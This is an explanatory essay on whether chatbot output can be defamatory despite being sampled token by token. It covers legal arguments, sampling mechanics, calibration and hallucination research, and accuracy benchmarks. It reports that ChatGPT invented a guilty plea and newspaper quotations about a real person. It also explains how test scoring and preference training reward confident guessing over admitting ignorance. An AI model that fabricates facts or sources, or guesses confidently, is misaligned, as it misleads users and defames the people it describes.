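# The "stochastic parrot" argument that language model output cannot be taken as assertions of fact

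## The argument and where it came from

According to the "stochastic parrot" argument, nobody can take a chatbot's output as a statement of fact, because the software picks its words one at a time by chance, much as a Scrabble player draws tiles from a bag. The argument comes up mostly in defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. A defamation claim fails if the words did not state a fact. Many who make the argument call the software a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues.

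The tile comparison reached a wide audience through a legal blog. In March 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA and a former programmer, asked ChatGPT about accusations against a man he calls R.R. Volokh had helped to publish a real accusation that R.R. arranged fraudulent court orders to hide online criticism of his clients. ChatGPT's answer added that R.R. had pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. When Volokh asked for the source, ChatGPT changed the date of the plea to 2018 and added a count of aggravated identity theft. In response to further questions, it gave quotations attributed to Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post. Volokh reported in *Large Libel Models*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that he looked for the quotations and for any such prosecution and found neither.

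Many people who replied to Volokh said that ChatGPT's output could not be libel. The Volokh Conspiracy's follow-up, *Why ChatGPT Output Could Be Libelous*, describes this objection as common "especially among the more technically savvy". The argument was that a predictive algorithm chooses each word by how often it appears near the neighbouring words in the training data, so the result shouldn't legally count as a factual claim. People compared ChatGPT to a Ouija board, Boggle, "pulling Scrabble tiles from the bag one at a time", and a typewriter, sometimes with an infinite supply of monkeys. Volokh disagreed, mainly because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promotes it as a source of facts.

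The same images turned up three months later, when the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had made up. In the comments on Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* (2023), one person imagined shaking a box of Scrabble tiles, drawing out an insult and suing whoever made the box. Another compared ChatGPT to a parrot that people are free to record, whose sentences mean something to listeners but nothing to the parrot. A third wrote that "Lies require intent", which ChatGPT lacks. A fourth noted that OpenAI tells users to check the answers, and blamed users who don't. The commenters were mostly on the same side, but their arguments differed. The Scrabble comparison concerns how the text is produced, the point about intent concerns who vouches for it, and the advice to check concerns how readers should treat it.

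### Terms

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. Given some context, it estimates how likely each possible token is, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model takes in the user's prompt, produces one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats until the answer is long enough. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) explain this loop plainly in *Intentionally Unintentional*, an article on AI and free speech. Sampling, the step people have in mind when they talk about tiles, means choosing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

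A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces in the same form as a true one, such as R.R.'s guilty plea. An assertion is an utterance that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for its truth. "It's raining" is normally an assertion, but not when an actor says it on stage.

Defamation is a false and damaging statement about someone, which the defendant has communicated to a third person. Lawyers call the written form libel and the spoken form slander, as Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel* explains. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists what a plaintiff in the United States has to establish:

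- publication to a third party (one reader is enough);
- a false statement of fact about the plaintiff;
- the required degree of fault;
- harm to the plaintiff's reputation.

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing and over what. A private person can often recover for negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that they acted out of spite. Volokh goes through the combinations in an interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023).

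An accuracy warning is a provider's notice that its system's answers may be wrong. In 2023, Google warned under the prompt box of its chatbot Bard that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information". Volokh quotes this warning in a later post in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* series.

### The octopus

The idea behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" is slightly older than the phrase itself. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression in some language and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. Text contains only the expressions and not the intents, so on this account a model trained on text alone cannot learn the relation,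 however much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller's illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and after a while it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply that way to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, and O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

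Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have marked how sentences relate. They also wrote that text-only models had probably learned "something about meaning", an incomplete reflection of it. The claim that the octopus thought experiment shows chatbots can't mean anything therefore goes further than their argument, especially when developers have trained the chatbots on more than raw text.

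For defamation, A is the important character because she believes the messages. Bender and Koller explain that people who produce English sentences usually have intentions, so A assumes that this sender does too and works out what the words conventionally mean. They distinguish that conventional meaning, which belongs to the English language, from what the sender had in mind. On this account, any sense the messages have for A comes from her and not from the octopus. If O had sent the string "B's brother is a thief", O would have meant nothing by it, but A would have understood it and probably thought less of the brother.

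### The parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared the next year, under the names of Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whom Columbia Journalism Review names as Margaret Mitchell. Defamation was not its subject. The paper is about the costs of building ever larger models: the energy, the training data that nobody can document, the research effort spent on beating benchmarks. The parrot comes in late, in a section on what happens when synthetic text reaches people. A language model, Bender and colleagues wrote there, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" just means involving chance.)

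The sentences around the definition are about readers, and they weigh against the tile argument, although the definition sounds like that argument and lawyers and commenters have used it that way. Bender and colleagues wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They thought the technology dangerous because people can't help reading fluent text in their own language as the message of somebody who means it and answers for it. In one of their examples, GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, answers a question about the leader of the Wagner mercenary group with a full paragraph on a named man's career, including dates and commands. In another, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" of his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was fluent, and nothing in it alerted readers to the error.

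"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes the lack of a speaker as a hazard. Synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or entity being accountable for it, and the paper counts responsibility for truthfulness as part of that accountability. It would be odd to read this warning as a reason why nobody should be accountable.

The 2021 paper and the random-tile argument both hold that the model means nothing by its output, but they disagree about how readers take it. Bender and colleagues held that readers supply a meaning the model never had and are misled by the result, whereas the defence in a libel case needs readers who are not misled. One passage in the paper gives the defence some support, describing users who look for dangerous information "knowing that what they were getting was synthetic and therefore not credible", but those users already know what they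 are reading. The paper's warning doesn't settle the legal question either. It rests on examples and linguistic theory and doesn't measure how many people believe chatbots, and a court asks about a *reasonable* reader, who may be warier than real readers.

### The premises

Put in order, the argument looks something like this:

1. A language model produces its text by sampling one token after another, so the text is random. (The generation claim.)
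2. Nobody asserts the text. The model has no beliefs or intentions, and no person at the company wrote the sentence. (The speaker claim.)
3. No reasonable reader takes the text as stating facts. (The reader claim.)
4. Words that no reasonable reader takes as stating facts cannot be defamatory.
5. Therefore a language model's output cannot be defamatory.

Premise 4 is ordinary American law, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) states the same rule in its account of the Walters case. The conclusion follows from premise 4 and the reader claim alone, so the argument would still be valid without the claims about tokens and intentions. Without the reader claim, the remaining premises imply nothing about defamation.

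The other two claims do not seem to support the conclusion without it. Suppose a fault in a court's computer swaps names at random in its list of convictions. Chance picked the name, and no clerk wrote the false entry or believes it, but an employer who looks up a job applicant will still read that the applicant is a criminal. ChatGPT uses the same sampling to write fiction and to answer factual queries. In the Technology Policy Institute interview, Volokh says that if he asks it for a short story in which a certain man commits a crime, he knows the result is fiction, whereas the answer to a factual query looks like a factual assertion.

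The claim that AI output has no speaker has the most serious academic following. The law professor James Grimmelmann names Dan Burk's "Asemic Defamation" (2024) as the "most pungent" case that AI output isn't meaningful enough to defame anyone ("asemic" means without meaning). Grimmelmann's course notes, *AI and Defamation*, are a good guide to this literature and cover the meaning of the output and the trust of readers separately. Burk's case suggests that readers' understanding doesn't matter, because without a speaker there is no statement, and so no false statement of fact. But the test in a libel case, in the passage Volokh quotes, is whether the words "would reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact", and how words appear depends on the people reading them.

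The claim that a language model is not a speaker does not by itself settle whether companies should be liable for its output. Some people infer from it that they should not be. Atkinson and colleagues also argue that models lack communicative intent, "akin to stochastic parrots", and that their output is therefore not speech. But they conclude that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, should not protect the output, so that governments can regulate AI more freely. They quote two other scholars, Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who fear that counting the output as speech would get in the way of "attaching liability to harmful outputs".

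The random-tile argument lacks a premise that connects the machine to the reader. That premise would be roughly that reasonable readers know the text is produced this way and therefore don't believe what it appears to state. A review of Volokh's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, includes this premise when it describes the suggestion he was answering, which was that readers would discount the output as they would a document they *know* monkeys had typed.

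The tile comparison hides this premise, because it comes with the knowledge already in place. A Scrabble player has a hand in the bag. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a job applicant sees a finished paragraph, perhaps with a quotation from Reuters in it, and no bag. (The Ouija board was a risky choice for the defence, since plenty of people have believed what it spelled out.)

Knowing that a language model's text is sampled at random might not be enough to show that the text is uninformative. Pollsters choose their respondents at random, and readers who know this still learn something from the poll. Whether randomness makes a text uninformative depends on what is chosen at random, and the word "random" in the claim about generation does not specify this.

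A more legal version of the argument relies on warnings to readers instead of the comparison with Scrabble tiles. *Can AI Defame?*, a preview of the defences by the law firm Crowell & Moring, starts from the premise that standard guidance tells people to verify a model's output before relying on it, and that accuracy warnings repeat the message. Defendants can then argue that no reasonable recipient would understand the output as a statement of fact. This is better than the comparison with monkeys because it offers a reason to think that readers have the knowledge the argument depends on. But advice to check an answer makes sense only if the answer states something that could be true or false, and a reader who follows the advice has already taken it that way.

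## How sampling from a language model differs from drawing tiles

An English Scrabble set has 100 tiles, so it is easy to work out how often a player would spell a given name by luck. Take Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI. The bag holds two Ws, nine As, four Ls, six Ts, twelve Es, six Rs and four Ss. The chance of drawing W-A-L-T-E-R-S in that order, without putting any tiles back, is

2/100 × 9/99 × 4/98 × 6/97 × 12/96 × 6/95 × 4/94,

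or about 1 in 648 million. A monkey hitting 26 letter keys at random does worse, because a keyboard gives E no better odds than W. Its chance is 1 in 26⁷, about 1 in 8 billion.

Random typing is much less likely to produce an accusation than a surname alone. "Walters embezzled funds" has 23 characters, including spaces, and a monkey choosing at random among 26 letters and a space would type it correctly about once in 8 × 10³² attempts. The infinite supply of monkeys that some of Volokh's readers imagined would certainly type it, but they would also type its denial and every misspelling of both. Anyone who found the accusation among all that text would learn nothing about Walters, and this intuition makes the tile comparison persuasive.

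Chatbots write names and accusations all the time, and randomly drawn tiles would rarely spell them, so nobody can mean the comparison literally. It must mean that language models share some feature of drawing tiles. The two relevant features are that somebody fills the bag before anyone asks a question, and that the tiles already drawn hardly affect the next one. After you draw a Q from a full Scrabble bag, the chance of drawing a U next is 4 in 99, whereas in English text a U nearly always follows a Q.

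### Shannon's approximations to English

There are several steps between a bag of letters and English prose. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, generated a sample of text at each of six. These are short pieces of them:

| Rule for picking the next symbol | Sample |
|---|---|
| 26 letters and a space, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
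| Letters at their English frequencies | RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Letter depends on the one before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Letter depends on the two before | WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID |
| Whole words at their English frequencies | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Word depends on the one before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

The monkey belongs in the top row. The Scrabble bag belongs roughly in the second, because twelve of its 100 tiles are Es and two are Ws, which matches the probabilities of 0.12 and 0.02 that Shannon gave those letters.

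From the third row on, Shannon mostly worked by hand from ordinary books. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he found the same letter and wrote down the one after it. He produced the last row the same way, using words instead of letters. Every sample in the table is random, but the later ones look much more like English because each choice depends on more of the patterns in written English. Shannon noticed that the samples stay coherent over about twice as many letters or words as the rule takes into account. The last one contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", ten words that could easily appear in a real sentence. He stopped there because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

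Even a computer could not count what follows every possible passage, because there are too many passages. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just 20 tokens. Most passages of even modest length are therefore new, and no table of frequencies could have an entry for what comes after them.

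The word-counting algorithm that Volokh's critics had in mind is fairly close to Shannon's last row. ChatGPT works differently because it has to compute a score for every possible continuation of a text, even if nobody has written that text before.

### One token at a time

To produce an answer, a chatbot's software repeats a short cycle:

1. It feeds the model all the text so far, including the provider's instructions, the conversation, any documents and the part of the answer already written.
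2. The model turns this text into a long list of numbers, h, that can reflect any part of it.
3. For each token i in its vocabulary, the model computes a score, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. The numbers wᵢ and bᵢ come from training and stay the same in every conversation, while h changes with the text.
4. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
5. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and goes back to the start.

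After each token, a language model recalculates the probabilities for the next one based on the text so far, as if it were emptying a Scrabble bag after every draw and refilling it to suit the tiles on the table. A token that is almost certain after one sentence can be almost impossible after another.

The softmax formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

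Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are in the running: Canberra with a score of 5, Sydney with 3 and Melbourne with 1. (These scores are invented.) At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row here:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
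| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |

The temperature changes the odds but not the scores or their order. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers language models in tutoring software, explains that temperature "does not change what the model knows". Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, using as few as it needs for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. With a total of 90% at temperature 1, it would keep Canberra and Sydney, and Melbourne could never be drawn.

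Shannon's paper also gives a measure of how random a draw is. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is zero bits when the outcome is certain and rises as the outcomes become more numerous and closer to equally likely. The first tile from a full Scrabble bag has an entropy of about 4.4 bits. The draw among the three cities has about 0.64 bits at temperature 1 and 0.13 bits at temperature 0.5. Some draws from a real model have many plausible outcomes, for instance at the start of a story, so the city figures don't indicate the entropy of the average token. But calling the text "random" doesn't specify how random it is, and the entropy of a draw can be very small.

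Low randomness doesn't make the text accurate. If Sydney had the score of 5 and Canberra the score of 3, the entropy would be the same, but the answer would usually be wrong.

### Taking the chance out

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it divides by the temperature. Software that offers this setting usually picks the token with the highest score every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw.

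A greedy model still answers questions. With the scores above, it would name Canberra every time. If training had given Sydney the highest score, it would give that wrong answer every time. If unlucky draws caused all hallucinations, developers could have eliminated them by setting the temperature to zero.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for their first 102 tokens, and all of them gave the physicist's date of birth as May 11, 1918. They first differed on his place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In total, there were 80 different answers.

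Thinking Machines traced these differences to the servers rather than to a random draw. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different beginning. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

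The date of birth in those 1,000 identical answers is as much a claim as it would be in a randomly sampled answer. If chance stopped a sentence from being a statement of fact, a chatbot using greedy decoding would make such a statement by printing R.R.'s guilty plea, but a chatbot using sampling would not, although both printed the same words. A court would seem to have little reason to want that result.

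Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a language model samples a token, the computer typically uses a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting value, or seed. Their tutorial includes a program that starts two copies of GPT-2 from one seed, so both should write the same "random" text. An engineer who controls the seed, the prompt and the hardware can replay a sampled answer exactly.

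A statement can be derived from statistics and still be an assertion. A weather office that calculates a 90% chance of rain and publishes "Rain tomorrow" has made a claim about tomorrow, which people use to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A defender of the tile argument might reply that "stochastic" refers to the scores, which come from statistics about text, rather than to the draw, but the weather forecast comes from statistics too. If the defender objects instead that forecasters stand behind the forecast and nobody stands behind ChatGPT's output, the objection is about the missing speaker and no longer depends on randomness.

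### Preference training and search

At this stage the model only predicts text. Developers call it a base model, and it makes a poor chatbot. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many questions in its training data come from exams and quizzes.

To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a number, called a reward, that predicts what raters will pick. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

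exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. This is softmax again, with two candidates and a temperature of 1. The developers then adjust the chatbot's internal numbers to make high-reward answers more likely, typically with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

Preference training keeps the cycle of scoring and drawing but changes what the scores mean. A base model scores a token highly if it is likely to come next in text like its training data. After preference training, the score also depends on whether raters liked answers that continued that way. Raters generally like direct answers, and developers commonly ask them to favour accurate ones. The answer to a factual query looks like a factual assertion partly because a company trained the model to answer such queries, and drawing tiles from a bag involves no similar training.

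Preference training is a weaker guarantee of truth. Raters can reward accuracy only where they can recognise it, and a confident paragraph about an obscure lawyer's guilty plea may look better to them than "I don't know". Developers can do more to reward accuracy where a computer can check the answer, as with the mathematics problems Thinking Machines used in some of its training experiments. No comparable answer key exists for the past of every private person a user might ask about.

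Search works differently, because it changes the text that the model receives but not how the model computes its scores. The model writes a string of tokens that the surrounding software recognises as a search request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text so far, and the model continues from there. A chatbot with search that answers a question about R.R. can therefore draw its next token based on text that includes a court record or a news report. To match this, a Scrabble player would have to stop after every few tiles, look something up and restock the bag based on what they found.

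Sampling can also affect what a search returns. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token in a database query can bring back different records, as when a request for customers whose status is "active" becomes one for those who are "active" or "pending". In a search about a person, a different middle initial could bring back somebody else's conviction. The model may also misread or misreport a page it retrieves. Search results let the model base its answer on a source, but sampling doesn't check the answer against that source.

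### What the tile comparison gets right

The random draw does happen, and users of some recent models can't turn it off. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message showing that at least one GPT-5 model allows only a temperature of 1. So although greedy decoding is a good way to test the argument, these products don't run that way.

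The same question can also get different answers. At the odds in the middle row of the table, about 117 of 1,000 people who asked for the capital of Australia would read that it is Sydney. The mistake could then grow, because the software adds "Sydney" to the text and every later token has to fit it. The next sentence might explain how Sydney became the capital. An unlucky draw near the start can thus produce a whole paragraph of consistent falsehood, which is more worrying than a rack of unrelated letters.

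Variation like this makes errors hard to study afterwards, and an attempt to reproduce ChatGPT's error about Walters failed. The variation helps the defence less than it may appear to, because defamation requires only one reader. The 117 people who read "Sydney" did not see the answers that the other 883 received.

Sampling from a language model also resembles drawing tiles in that neither process checks whether the resulting sentence is true. The softmax formula uses only scores and a temperature, and has no term for facts such as where Australia's parliament sits. It converts a badly trained model's scores into probabilities in the same way as a good model's. Any connection between the answer and the facts has to come from the training that produced the scores or from the text the model receives.

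A Scrabble bag has neither of these. It holds twelve Es whatever Walters did, so no sequence of tiles could be evidence about him. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's probabilities vary with the facts.

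## Experiments on whether model output carries information about the world

A report is evidence for a claim if it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that 1% of the people in some group have faced a lawsuit for fraud. A chatbot answers a question about each of them, and it reports a fraud suit for 90% of those who faced one and for 0.5% of the rest. (These are made-up rates.) In a group of 10,000, that means correct reports about 90 of the 100 people who faced a suit, and false reports about roughly 50 of the other 9,900. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with a report really faced a suit:

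P(suit | report) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) ≈ 0.65.

The report raises the probability from 1% to about 65%. A Ouija board that spells "fraud" equally often for both groups leaves the probability at 1%, because the same rate appears in every term and cancels.

Only the ratio between the two rates matters, which is 180 to 1 for the chatbot and 1 to 1 for the board. The chatbot may well draw its tokens at random, as long as "fraud" comes out 180 times as often for people who faced a suit. So anyone who calls the text random, and means that readers can learn nothing from it, is making a claim about this ratio, and experiments can test it. (Whether a source that tracks the truth also asserts anything is a separate, philosophical question.)

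In the example, the chatbot also falsely accuses about 50 people. They are worse off than if a Ouija board had accused them, because an employer who reads the chatbot's report has good reason to believe it.

### Calibration

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers can test whether a language model is calibrated because it computes a probability for every token.

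Calibration alone doesn't show that a model's output carries information about the world. A random guesser who gives each option on a four-choice exam a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated, since the guesses are right about a quarter of the time. The probabilities carry information only if they also differ between right and wrong answers.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that three early models, including GPT-2, gave to their answers matched the models' accuracy. They concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

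Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a different result with larger models at Anthropic. They tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Each letter is a single token, which keeps a model from splitting its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". In this format the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

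Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer open-ended questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave "true" a probability above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. This worked well only when the prompt included some examples. Without them, the probability was usually near 50%.

They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question, the training target was the number of correct answers among 30 sampled at temperature 1. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model mostly got right received a higher prediction than one it mostly got wrong. Chance would give 50%. After training only on trivia, the model scored 86% on new trivia questions, 93% on arithmetic and 61% on a story-completion task. So its predictions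 did carry information about its own accuracy, but much less on some unfamiliar tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues found that preference training worsened calibration by concentrating probability on whatever earned the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests. In the example of Australia's capital, that would lower the probability of Canberra from 87% to 61%. OpenAI found a similar effect in GPT-4 in 2023. Its plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after further training.

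A person using a chatbot normally doesn't see these probabilities, so the word "Canberra" looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 61% or 98%.

### Known and unknown names

Other researchers have looked for this information inside the models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

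They then used a sparse autoencoder to search the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a name. This tool breaks each list down into a few components from a large stock. Researchers call these components features, and many correspond to a recognisable subject. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The first responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and the second to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine".

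A correlation like this could be a side effect, so Ferrando and colleagues tested whether changing the features changes the model's answers. They replaced x, the model's list of numbers at some point in its computation, with x + αd, where d is the direction of a feature and α sets the strength of the push. They tried this on the chatbot version of the smaller model with 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing towards "unknown" made the model decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when pushed towards "known".

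The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* compares the mechanism in Gemma with a related one that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of him. After they turned up the features for familiar names, it named seemingly random sports, including chess.

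The mechanism can also misfire without anyone interfering. When Anthropic's team asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Features for familiar names were weakly active, which was enough to hold back the refusal, and the model gave a likely title. When the team suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

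This suggests that models may invent biographies when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal to answer, but the model has learned few facts about the person. The model then fills in details that are common in biographies of similar people. Slightly famous people, such as a radio host or a lawyer with a few press mentions, may therefore be most at risk. That is a guess, since these experiments used simpler questions and different models from the ones in the libel disputes.

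The features seem to mark familiarity more than truth. The forum post reports that Gemma, when prompted in Arabic, confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering worked on this false answer too.

These experiments leave a lot unexplained. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, and the interesting effects generally required pushing features far beyond their normal levels. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model. Neel Nanda, who worked on the Gemma study, later said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had moved to "a more pragmatic vision" of research on models' internals, built around tasks with testable results. An expert witness could not yet examine a chatbot's internals and determine why it accused somebody.

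### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical account of hallucination. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns and the same words come up often. Birthdays have no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict one it has never seen. It can only guess among 365 dates, and it will be wrong with probability 364/365.

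How often will a model face a person it has never seen? Suppose the training text consists of N true statements, each giving one person's birthday, and let p_c be the probability that a statement is about person c. The chance that the next statement is about somebody missing from the first N is, on average,

M = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^N.

Nobody can measure M directly, because it concerns people who aren't in the text. But anyone with the text can count the people who appear in it exactly once. The average number of them is Σ N p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1), so their statements make up an average share of

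S = Σ p_c (1 − p_c)^(N−1).

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_c in each term. That factor is almost exactly 1 for a rarely mentioned person, and both terms are close to zero for a person mentioned often, so S is a good estimate of M. This way of estimating M goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a language model is trained on statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about people who appear only once. Then about 20% of new, similar questions will be about people who don't appear in the training text. If the model always names a date, it will get about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions wrong, even though every statement in its training text was true.

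A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so the full theorem has to allow for that. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. With a billion statements, the two middle terms together take off only about one percentage point. A model that always says "I don't know" has a large δ and makes no errors. But base training rewards models for matching the text, which pushes δ towards zero and leaves the errors in place. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

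Their proof doesn't depend on the model producing one token at a time, a detail they give little weight because people also speak word by word. The errors come from missing information, so a system that wrote whole paragraphs at once would make them too.

The theory is about text more than the world. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version of the theory, points out that the earlier version has no independent notion of truth. In that version, a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the kind of document the training text came from. Kalai and colleagues separate true statements from false ones but assume that the training text contains only true ones. A model can learn a false accusation printed in a newspaper as easily as a true one.

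Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

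Their remedy is to take off points for mistakes and tell the model how many. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

### How accurate the answers are

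*AA-Omniscience* (2025) counts mistakes on a set of hard factual questions from many fields. It reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and a hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, lists on its site an accuracy of 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 43. Out of 100 questions, the model therefore gets about 67 right and 24 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9.

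| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 |

The improvement in a year is large, and easier questions don't explain it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

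But Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to about 24 of the 33 questions it didn't get right, so it had learned many more facts and still guessed a lot. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 1%. This means it almost never gives a wrong answer to a question it can't get right, though that is not much use to somebody who wants an answer.

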